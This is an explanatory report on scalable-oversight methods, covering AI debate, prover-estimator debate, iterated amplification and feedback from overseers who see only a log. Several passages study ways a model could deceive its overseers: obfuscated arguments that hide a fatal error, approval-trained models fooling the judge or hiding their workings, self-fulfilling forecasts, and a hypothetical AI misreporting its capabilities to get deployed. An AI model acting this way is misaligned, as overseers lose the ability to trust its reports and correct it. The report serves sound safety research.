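Debate adds a second AI system that earns its reward by exposing flaws, which an assistant in recursive reward modelling may have no reason to tell the user about. Everitt and colleagues introduce the idea with the question of how to keep the climate healthy for the next 100 years. Trainers cannot follow an AI's advice for a century before deciding whether to reward it, but in a debate they can give the reward as soon as a person has picked a winner.

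The diagram below is a shortened version of the debate that Irving and colleagues propose, in which Alice answers, Bob replies and Alice responds.

```
(question) ....> [answer: Alice] ....> [reply: Bob] ....> [rebuttal: Alice]
                        |                   |                     |
                        +-------------------+---------------------+

|

v
                   {reward: Alice} <--- (verdict) ---> {reward: Bob}
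```

The drawing omits the arrow from the question to the verdict, and the information links from the question and Alice's answer to the later statements, to stay readable. Alice's reward is 1 if the verdict favours her and 0 otherwise, and Bob's is 1 minus hers, so they can't both gain by agreeing on a lie. The verdict is the only parent of either reward, so Alice can affect her reward only by influencing the verdict. No arrow runs to the rewards from the state of the climate or the correct answer. Everitt and colleagues accept that the winning answer may be wrong.

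The information links are design choices. The link from Alice's answer to Bob's reply lets Bob attack what she said. Irving and colleagues consider having both debaters speak at once, which cuts that link within a round. This removes any advantage of going first or second, but may make the game harder to learn. They also consider adding a link from each debater's internal activations to the other's next statement. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

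When a question comes with more material than a person can read, such as the whole web, the judge sees only the parts that the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

### How the truth can reach the verdict

We can show that the debaters know the correct answer by adding a chance node for it, with information links to their statements. This creates a path from the correct answer through the statements to the verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, because a debater who knows the answer can argue against it.

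Suppose this is the only path, so the judge reacts only to the words. Alice always defends answer X and Bob always defends answer Y. The same speeches affect the judge in the same way whether X or Y is correct, so the debaters play the same game in both cases. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so Alice has the same chance of winning, *v*, in every equilibrium. If X and Y are equally likely to be correct, the judge is right with probability ½*v* + ½(1 − *v*) = ½, however skilled the debaters are.

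The diagram therefore needs another arrow into the verdict, from something that depends on the correct answer and that the debaters can't fake. This source could be a passage the judge can look up, a function the judge can run, or a logical step simple enough to check. The judge doesn't need to work out the answer from this evidence alone, since the debaters can find the piece that settles their disagreement. But the evidence must give true statements an advantage over false ones.

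The size of the advantage depends on the judge. Suppose Alice knows whether a patch is correct, and either tells the truth or lies. Bob then has to contradict her. If she lied, his objection is true and persuades the judge with probability *t*. If she told the truth, his objection is false and persuades the judge with probability *f*. Alice wins with probability 1 − *f* if she is honest and 1 − *t* if she lies, so she is more likely to win by being honest when *t* is greater than *f*.

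| Judge | *t* | *f* | Alice wins if honest | Alice wins if lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds true objections more convincing | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| Finds false objections more convincing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% |

The graph is the same for both judges, but at equilibrium Alice always tells the truth with the first and always lies with the second. The first judge still decides 40% of debates wrongly at equilibrium. This matters less than it seems to because training aims to make Alice's answers honest, and Irving and colleagues propose using those answers without a debate after training.

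Their central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which in this example means that *t* is greater than *f*. If the claim holds, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Two reasons for optimism are that a debater needs to find only one flaw in the opponent's case and that the judge can be wrong for most of the debate. In their holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement, as long as the final verdict goes to the debater whose last point has no good answer.

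Irving and colleagues also explain why the claim might fail. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a judge may reject a true objection to a popular falsehood. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies that include taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. Their main theoretical result assumes an ideal judge, so whether human judges are good enough remains an empirical question.

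### What debate can decide with an ideal judge

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Computer scientists roughly define feasible computation this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For a question of length n, the computer could check 2ⁿ cases one at a time, storing only the current case and a running total.

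A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide only problems solvable in polynomial time. If an AI can show the judge a proposed solution, the judge can also decide whether a solution exists for any problem in NP, the larger class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Letting an opponent object allows the judge to decide still more problems, and so does each further turn. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

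Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob challenges the second half.
2. She says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16.
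3. She says there is one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

The judge has added a few small numbers and checked one number for primality. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many to count, would need only 100 halvings. The final check is the arrow through which the truth affects the verdict, and the earlier moves connect that check to Alice's original answer. Alice cannot avoid the check, because if her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false.

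*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob named, then Alice's values for its output and two inputs. For a computation with *s* operations, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations.

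These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes. A judge with a 1% chance of misreading each bit would read all 23 correctly only about 79% of the time. In the prime-counting debate, Bob also has to know which half contains the false count, and finding out may require an enormous computation. Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in the class.

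### A judge who sees six pixels

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one of them had to argue for a false label. They took turns showing the judge one pixel at a time until they had revealed four or six pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two labels it rated more likely.

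| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar's label not fixed | Debate, liar's label fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns show how often the honest debater won. When the liar did not have to commit to a label in advance, it won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. Making the liar commit helped the honest debater a great deal, even though the researchers tried all nine false labels for each image and counted a win for the liar if any worked.

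The debaters could choose pixels misleadingly but could not lie about them, so the experiment guaranteed an arrow from the truth to the verdict. A debate in words may lack that arrow. The rules also allowed the debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. Irving and colleagues think this restriction is probably why the most successful lies included presenting a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest debater was not allowed to disprove an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

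The debaters were also not trained. They chose their pixels with a search algorithm that could query the judge without limit, and the judge stayed fixed. The experiment shows that near-optimal play can favour honesty with a weak judge, but it doesn't test whether training would lead to such play. Later experiments have used human judges and language models.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that when people acted as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for this problem and thought it might also limit amplification.

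*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can factor a large enough number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that the number is prime. To defend the claim, she divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he doesn't know which. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the right range. Alice then divides that range into ten, and he has to guess again. After six rounds, the chance that he chose the right range every time is one in a million.

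In the diagram, Bob has an information link from the correct answer but none from the location of the error, which is a latent variable for him. The PSPACE result assumes that he has both links. The judge can't solve the problem by believing Bob whenever he says there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say this about any long argument, including a correct one.

With obfuscation, a lie takes little effort to tell and an enormous amount to refute, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues hoped for. Alice doesn't need to know where the error is.

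### Doubly efficient debate

One response, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob either accepts the argument or names a step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

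In this protocol, Bob can find an error because he can go through the argument one step at a time. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which she can't do in polynomial time. She could still lie about the number, but she couldn't hide the error in a range too large to search.

Some steps depend on human judgements about which people disagree. In an example from the paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the AI has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to the raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to three quarters.

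This version needs a limit on how much small changes in human judgement can affect the result. If each answer's probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K*ε, for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K*, but for a fixed *K* it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With *K* = 1, the protocol specifies about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step. (The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.) A practical version would have to use far fewer judgements.

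The protocol also applies only when Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be too long to write even if the AI's own reasoning is short. If making the reasoning checkable by humans cubed the number of steps, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Alice would then have to summarise the argument and expand only the disputed parts, which would again let her hide an error.

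### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the summaries but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down, and Bob estimates the probabilities of the new subclaims.

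In ordinary debate, both rewards depend only on the final verdict. Here Alice also gains or loses reward in every round, depending on how far Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one and whether she predicted the direction of the disagreement. In the last round, the judge's own answer replaces Bob's estimate. Bob always receives the opposite of Alice's reward. At the start, Alice also receives a small reward whose average rises with the probability Bob gives her original answer.

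In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each statement a probability of 90% and Alice's original claim a probability of zero. If Alice can't find the factor either, she can't tell which of Bob's probabilities are too high or too low, so on average her bets earn nothing. She also loses the opening reward she would have received for truthfully saying that the number is not prime, so Bob wins by stating his uncertainty accurately.

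This creates a new difficulty for honest provers, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 100-step proof in which every step must be correct has a ρ of 100. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the proof is certain to fail even though each step is 99% likely to be right.

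Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she can earn a positive average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob has a policy that limits her gain and needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. The second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may cause a true answer to lose but doesn't help a false one win. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the definition of stability that made an earlier version of the main theorem wrong.

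The equilibrium in this protocol is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a policy first, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can. Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers almost all questions correctly at every such equilibrium. However, training may not reach one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that small language models trained on the protocol settled into uninformative strategies instead.

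The computation and training required also limit which arguments the protocol can handle. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, a ρ of 4 would require about 1,000 debates and a ρ of 100 would require ten billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

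### When human judgement defines the truth

Both protocols ultimately depend on a person answering a small question. The 2023 and 2025 papers model the person as an *oracle*, a black box that the judge can consult. The correct answer to the large question is whatever someone would conclude by consulting the oracle whenever the argument calls for it. In a diagram, the arrow therefore runs from human judgement to the correct answer. If everyone shares a prejudice, it becomes part of what counts as correct.

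The debaters also have to predict the oracle's answers, since they can't ask a person about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate how well AI systems know human judgement. They leave open whether debate would still work if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. The 2025 paper also leaves systematic human errors to future work.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, keep the oracle but remove the second debater. They object that debate requires two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. Their main alternative works for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small proportion of the oracle's answers change. If the result can survive changes to 1% of the answers, for example, an AI has to falsify more than 1% of them to alter it, and a random check of 300 answers would catch at least one false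 answer with a probability of about 95%. In the actual protocol, later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the AI has to commit to its answers before the checks begin. Otherwise it could change them as the checks proceed.

Robustness also gives some protection against human mistakes if they affect few enough answers. However, requiring it excludes many tasks people want overseen. Chen and colleagues and the 2023 paper both use the example of checking a long contract. The 2023 paper points out that a misplaced comma can cost millions, so the claim that every passage is correct is not robust. A random check would probably miss the comma, but an opposing debater who had found it could point it out.

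### When people can get the check wrong

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a claim is true or false regardless of what the person thinks, and the person checks it by a set procedure that they may carry out wrongly. In a diagram, the claim's truth and the person's reliability are separate parents of the check's result.

Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), which allows for the worst case, where every incorrectly performed check passes the false claim. If the AI gives an adequate response for a true claim with probability at least *a*, the claim passes with probability at least *a* × *c*. Over several checks, the bounds for each check multiply. More checks therefore make it harder for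 a false claim to pass, but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

In the paper's example, a person checks whether an AI has multiplied two matrices correctly. The person can redo the whole multiplication or make five quicker checks. If done correctly, each quicker check misses an error at most half the time. The target is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true claim at least 90%.

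| Method | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full check | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full check would catch every error if performed perfectly, but the example assumes that the person performs it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The full check therefore fails to meet the first target, while the five quick checks meet both. These reliability figures are assumed rather than measured on real people.

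Small checks don't always help. Suppose an organiser is checking a conference schedule against a list of 100 requirements, and performs each check correctly 90% of the time. If only one requirement is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of selecting it and a 0.9% chance of exposing it. To reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser would have to require it to pass 332 random checks. A good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing all of them is less than one in a trillion.

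A debater who knew about the broken requirement could point to it immediately, and the organiser would then have a 90% chance of confirming the problem. But this benefit depends on the organiser being 90% reliable on whichever requirement a debater chooses, not just on average. If the organiser always misreads the 10 requirements about sessions that run past midnight, and never misreads the others, a dishonest debater who has noticed this can pick one of those 10 every time.

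## How is amplification drawn, and what does it assume about the person combining answers?

In the basic form of amplification, the person chooses an answer without seeing the output of the AI being trained, and the AI is rewarded if its answer matches. In debate, by contrast, the judge hears the arguments before giving a verdict, so a debater can exploit the judge's blind spot.

Everitt and colleagues diagram this form under the name supervised iterated distillation and amplification. "Distillation" means that one new system learns to give directly the answers that a person reached with help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. One round goes like this:

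1. The user splits the question into simpler ones, such as what each design would cost to build and which groups of passengers it would serve badly.
2. Existing systems, Xₖ, answer the simpler questions.
3. The user combines these subanswers into an estimate of which design is better.
4. A stronger system, Xₖ₊₁, answers the original question by itself and earns reward for matching the estimate.

In the next round Xₖ₊₁ answers the simpler questions, so the user can take on a harder one. The description translates into this diagram:

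```
(question) ................> [new answer] ---------> {reward}
    |                                                   ^
    v                                                   |
(subquestions) ---> (subanswers) ---> (estimate) -------+
```

The diagram omits the arrows from the question and the subquestions to the estimate. The subanswers form a chance node because Xₖ is already trained. Everitt and colleagues do not draw the earlier systems as agents, treating them like the assistants in recursive reward modelling, a close relative of amplification.

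The only path from the new answer goes straight to the reward, so the path criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the estimate, the subanswers or anything in the user's mind, whatever the probabilities are. Knowing the estimate in advance would still help Xₖ₊₁, because its answer could then match every time. It therefore has an incentive to learn how the user thinks, but not to change how the user thinks. Matching a mistaken estimate earns the same reward as matching a correct one.

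This holds within one round. Across rounds there is a longer path, because today's new answer helps to shape tomorrow's estimate:

```
[answer, round 1] ---> (estimate, round 2) ---> {reward, round 2}
```

A system that maximised its total reward over both rounds could use this path. Hubinger gives the example of a model that keeps its answers simple, and so less useful, because a person who consults simple answers is easier to predict. Supervised training doesn't reward this strategy, because it compares each answer with its own label and gives no credit for effects on later labels. Hubinger still wants overseers to check that the trained system hasn't learned to choose answers by their consequences.

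### When the answer changes the label

Ordinary supervised learning also lacks this arrow. If someone labels a photograph "bus" before the system sees it, the system's answer can't change the label. Everitt and colleagues add that a system trained this way will keep acting after deployment as if its answers had no effect on the label, even if they do.

The arrow returns when the label comes from events that the answer can influence. Everitt and colleagues describe a respected system that predicts whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the prediction, lose confidence and withdraw, and the company fails. The path is answer → state of the world → reward, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world.

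Suppose the company has a 5% chance of failing if the system predicts survival, or if nobody reads the prediction. A published prediction of failure raises the chance to 97%.

| Prediction | Correct if people read it | Correct if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The company will survive | 95% | 95% |
| The company will fail | 97% | 5% |

A system that maximises accuracy on published predictions will predict that a healthy company will fail. Doing so raises the system's accuracy by two percentage points and the company's chance of failing by 92 percentage points.

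One remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017. After submitting a question, the user tosses a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whether or not the answer was correct. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and awards 1 or −1. Heads cuts the arrows into the reward, and tails cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. The system in the table would then predict survival, because only the last column affects its reward. However, the answers people use provide no training signal, and the remedy fails if an "unread" answer leaks or if the system can influence the machine that does the comparing.

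Amplification avoids the self-fulfilling prophecy in another way. The user makes the estimate from the subanswers instead of waiting a week for the outcome, so the system gets no reward for bankrupting the company. A published answer may still cause a bankruptcy, but training gives the system no reason to aim for one. This protection depends on the user making the estimate before reading the new answer, which could otherwise influence it.

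### When the person scores the answer

The path also returns if the person scores the new answer instead of writing an answer for it to match. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way, with a reward function learned from the user and their AI helpers. Hubinger calls the scoring version approval-based amplification and the matching version imitative amplification.

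```
(question) ....> [new answer] ---> (judgement) ---> {reward}

^
(subquestions) ---> (subanswers) -------+
```

The judgement now lies between the new answer and the reward, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on the judgement. If a user working from the subanswers reaches the correct estimate 82% of the time, then under imitation a wrong but persuasive answer can match the user's estimate at most 18% of the time. But when shown the answers, the same user might approve the correct one 82% of the time and the persuasive one 90% of the time. Approval training would then favour the persuasive answer, even though the user and the subanswers are the same.

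Hubinger warns that approval directly rewards a model for fooling the person, and may encourage it to hide facts or make its internal workings harder to inspect. The case for approval is that people may recognise a good idea they would never have had, which imitation can't reward because the idea would not match the estimate. But an attractive bad idea can also win approval, and if its flaws take years to appear, the method will look better than it is.

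The choice between imitation and approval also affects the subanswers. With unlimited data and perfect learning, imitation approaches the answers of an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Approval training puts a model between the people at every level, so the user's subanswers come from models trained to win approval. Hubinger mentions a version of approval training that removes this difference, in which the person scores the new answer by its distance from what they would have done before seeing it. This amounts to imitation, so it no longer rewards ideas the person would approve of but would not have thought of.

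### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the imitative version on five small computer science problems. A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, split each question and combined the subanswers, and a neural network, X, learned to answer the whole question in one step.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does repeating a fixed shuffle *k* times move an item? | Find where half the shuffles take it, then apply the other half | 7,000 |
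| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
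| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

To find where 20 shuffles move an item, the algorithm queries X for where 10 shuffles move it, then for where 10 more move it from there. X starts out answering at random, so at first these subanswers are useless. But the algorithm can answer questions about two or three shuffles without X, because it can look up single shuffles directly. X learns to copy those answers, so the algorithm can then use X to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and so on for larger numbers.

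Four processes ran at once. The algorithm answered some questions with X's help and recorded each of its decisions. A second network learned to predict those decisions. That network, again with X's help, produced a much larger set of questions and answers, and X trained on that set. The second network was included so that a future human expert would not have to take part in every example.

X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as an identical network trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, rather than tens of millions of correct answers, because learning to split a question once is much easier than learning to answer it.

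These results showed that training can be stable when a system's targets depend on its own earlier answers. They provided no evidence about people, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because the algorithm always chose workable subquestions and combined the answers by a correct rule. When the algorithm asked for a basic fact, such as whether two points were neighbours, it also immediately received the true answer rather than X's guess. In the diagram, this is an arrow from the truth to the estimate, and X's mistakes cannot remove it.

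Christiano and Amodei wrote in a post about the work that later versions would probably include feedback from actual humans. Wu and colleagues included it in a 2021 experiment on summarising books. That task can be divided along the parts of the text, but comparing transit systems has no such ready-made division.

### Splitting the question and combining the answers

Christiano and colleagues' main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone, though the improvement can be small and the work can be divided inefficiently. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the next system still has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, and the person doesn't have to manage office politics. Christiano and colleagues are encouraged that human organisations often outperform individuals despite such problems.

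The new system doesn't have to work through the subquestions itself. It may learn a shortcut for solving the whole problem, which matters because solving each piece separately can be very slow. But its training target still comes from the answers to the subquestions. Hubinger observes that imitative amplification will not solve a problem that can be solved only by an insight that no tree of smaller questions can reproduce.

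The person also has to ask the right questions, just as the user in recursive reward modelling has to list every aspect worth checking. If the user forgets to ask about the years of disruption during construction, the disruption has no path to the estimate. Christiano and colleagues expect to let the AI choose the questions eventually, and the user would then depend on Xₖ for the list of considerations as well as the facts.

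Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how many minutes of waiting are worth a million dollars. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to learn such preferences from the way people combine answers. For the transit system, nothing outside this process defines a good answer. Researchers could compare X's answer in the shortest-path task with the true distance, but the closest equivalent here is to build the system and see how it performs, which Christiano and colleagues say would take ten years.

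### How errors build up

Suppose a question needs ten subanswers, all of which must be right, and each is independently right 98% of the time. If the user combines them perfectly, the estimate is right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. A new system that matches every estimate is also right 82% of the time. If the next question needs ten answers from that system, the user's estimate depends on 100 of the original subanswers and is right with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%.

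This effect was mild in the 2018 experiments. When the algorithm combined X's answers, the results were slightly less accurate than X's answers to the simpler questions one level down, and X's imitation of those results was less accurate still. The losses stayed small because X kept practising the simpler questions and its error rates on them kept falling.

Some questions can tolerate a few wrong subanswers. If the user follows the majority of 11 subanswers, the estimate is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong, which would happen about three times in 100 million at the same error rate. The 82% and 13% apply to long proofs and engineering checklists, where one mistake makes the whole result wrong.

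Checking the subanswers or asking for each one several times can slow the build-up of errors. The table applies each method only to the original subanswers. "Shared" errors are those that all three copies of the system make on the same question.

| Method | Right after one layer | Right after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 82% | 13% |
| User finds and corrects nine in ten wrong subanswers | 98% | 82% |
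| Majority of three copies, independent errors | 99% | 89% |
| Majority of three copies, half of each copy's errors shared | 90% | 36% |
| Majority of three copies, all errors shared | 82% | 13% |

If three copies each err 2% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time. Shared errors remove this advantage, as they do for assistants in recursive reward modelling. Voting can also lower accuracy on hard questions. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, errors are independent, and the wrong copies all give the same answer, the majority is right 35% of the time.

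Errors that cluster across *different* subquestions can make the combined answer more accurate. If one misunderstanding caused all ten subanswers to fail together, and they otherwise all succeeded, the unchecked estimate would be right 98% of the time instead of 82%. But correlated errors prevent users from finding mistakes through repetition.

The shortest-path algorithm included a check that avoids some of this. To choose a first step, it got one candidate from X and a second either from X again or by picking a random neighbouring point from the network. It rejected any candidate that wasn't a neighbour, and if both were, it kept the one that was closer according to X. The choice of a random neighbour isn't affected by X's mistakes, although the final comparison still relied on X. For a question about transit policy, the equivalent would be a survey or a measurement, which takes longer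 to obtain than another copy's answer.

All these calculations assume that the earlier systems try to answer correctly. A system trying to mislead the user would not make its errors at random, and a 2% error rate would be enough if it could choose which answers to get wrong. To guard against this, Hubinger considers having the user and the current model inspect that model for deception each time it becomes the source of new targets. This team is at least as strong as any target the model learned from. The inspection could still fail if the model has become stronger than its targets, or if hiding a deception is easier than finding one.

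### When the pieces are disputed too

Amplification assumes that splitting a question eventually produces subquestions a person can answer reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt this for AI alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next AI is safe. This research produces an overall assessment of how likely that AI is to be *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

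One piece might be the question of how relevant an experiment is, given that it used a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts can understand the experiment completely and still disagree about what it implies for a much more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. They accept that splitting still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

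Imitation can also hide the disagreement. Suppose 60% of qualified people would call the experiment relevant, and the person making the estimate could be any of them, including those who disagree. A system that must give one answer, and is rewarded only for matching that person's answer, does best by always answering "relevant". Whoever uses that answer in the next round can't tell from it that the question was contested. Asking the system for a probability would preserve the 60%, but that figure is the share of people who hold the view, and the majority may be wrong.

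Bowkis and colleagues' other objection applies even when every subanswer is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely when the new AI is not scheming as when it is. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent will multiply ten factors of two and conclude that the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten results follow from one shared assumption about how AI systems behave, together they may be no stronger evidence than a single paper, which leaves the chance at 33%. In the diagram, the shared assumption is a common cause of the subanswers. The user has to know about it to combine the subanswers correctly, but ten accurate summaries might not mention it.

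Safety engineers already draw networks of probabilities to track such dependencies, and Bowkis and colleagues think the technique could help, though it can represent only the dependencies that someone has noticed. If an agent selected a few key papers, there would be fewer dependencies to track, but the user would have to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest training agents to condense a body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check a small set of studies more carefully. But because the score measures agreement with the original research, a condensed version could get a perfect score while repeating the original research's mistakes.

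## What happens when the overseer cannot see what the AI knows?

An overseer who can consult ten subanswers or two debaters may still know less than the AI being trained. The overseer may lack an observation, may have it but be unable to interpret it, or may interpret it with a wrong model of the world. All three produce bad feedback, but only a missing observation shows up in a diagram as a missing arrow.

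### Missing observations, unreadable observations and wrong models

A reviewer who never sees the test results lacks an observation. The diagram has no arrow from the results to the reviewer's judgement, and the remedy is to add one. The judge in the digit experiment also lacked observations, because it saw at most six pixels.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR (laser distance measurement) data to a human. The human receives the same data as the drone's AI but can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the AI can estimate the size and distance of nearby objects much better. The diagram would look the same if the human could read LiDAR fluently, because it would still have an arrow from the LiDAR data to the human's judgement. The probabilities would differ, because changes in the points affect an expert's judgement but hardly affect a novice's.

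As an example of a wrong model, Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who believes that his linesmen take bribes, although their offside calls are always right. A diagram of the world has an arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's call, which is missing from a diagram of the referee's beliefs. An ordinary diagram contains only one graph, so it can't represent both.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) points out that multi-agent influence diagrams assume all agents share correct beliefs about the game and about each other. The paper extends these diagrams by giving each agent its own *subjective diagram* and beliefs about the other agents' subjective diagrams.

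In one example, an AI has high capabilities with probability 10% and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The human already knows the AI's capabilities and is testing its honesty. But the AI believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system, so it always reports low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, the human notices the lie and does not deploy it. The AI averages 0.8, though honesty would have earned it 1. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes it is playing, so finding the equilibria of either diagram would not predict it. Here the AI has the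 wrong model, but the same method can represent a mistaken overseer.

### Rating work from a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on feedback from a person who sees only part of what the AI did. The person compares pairs of attempts, and a learning algorithm infers from these comparisons how much each attempt is worth. The paper doesn't use influence diagrams, so the one below is original to this report.

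```
[actions] ---> (events) ---> (log) ---> (estimate) ---> {reward}
                  |
                  +---> (true value)
```

The drawing omits the information link from the events to the AI's later actions. The AI sees everything that happens, while the person sees only the log. No arrow leads from the true value to the reward.

The person first assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log, then averages their values:

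```
estimate(log) = sum over events of  P(events | log) × value(events)
```

Given two logs, the person is more likely to choose the one with the higher estimate, and the probability of choosing it grows with the difference between the estimates according to a known formula. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can therefore work out the difference between any two estimates.

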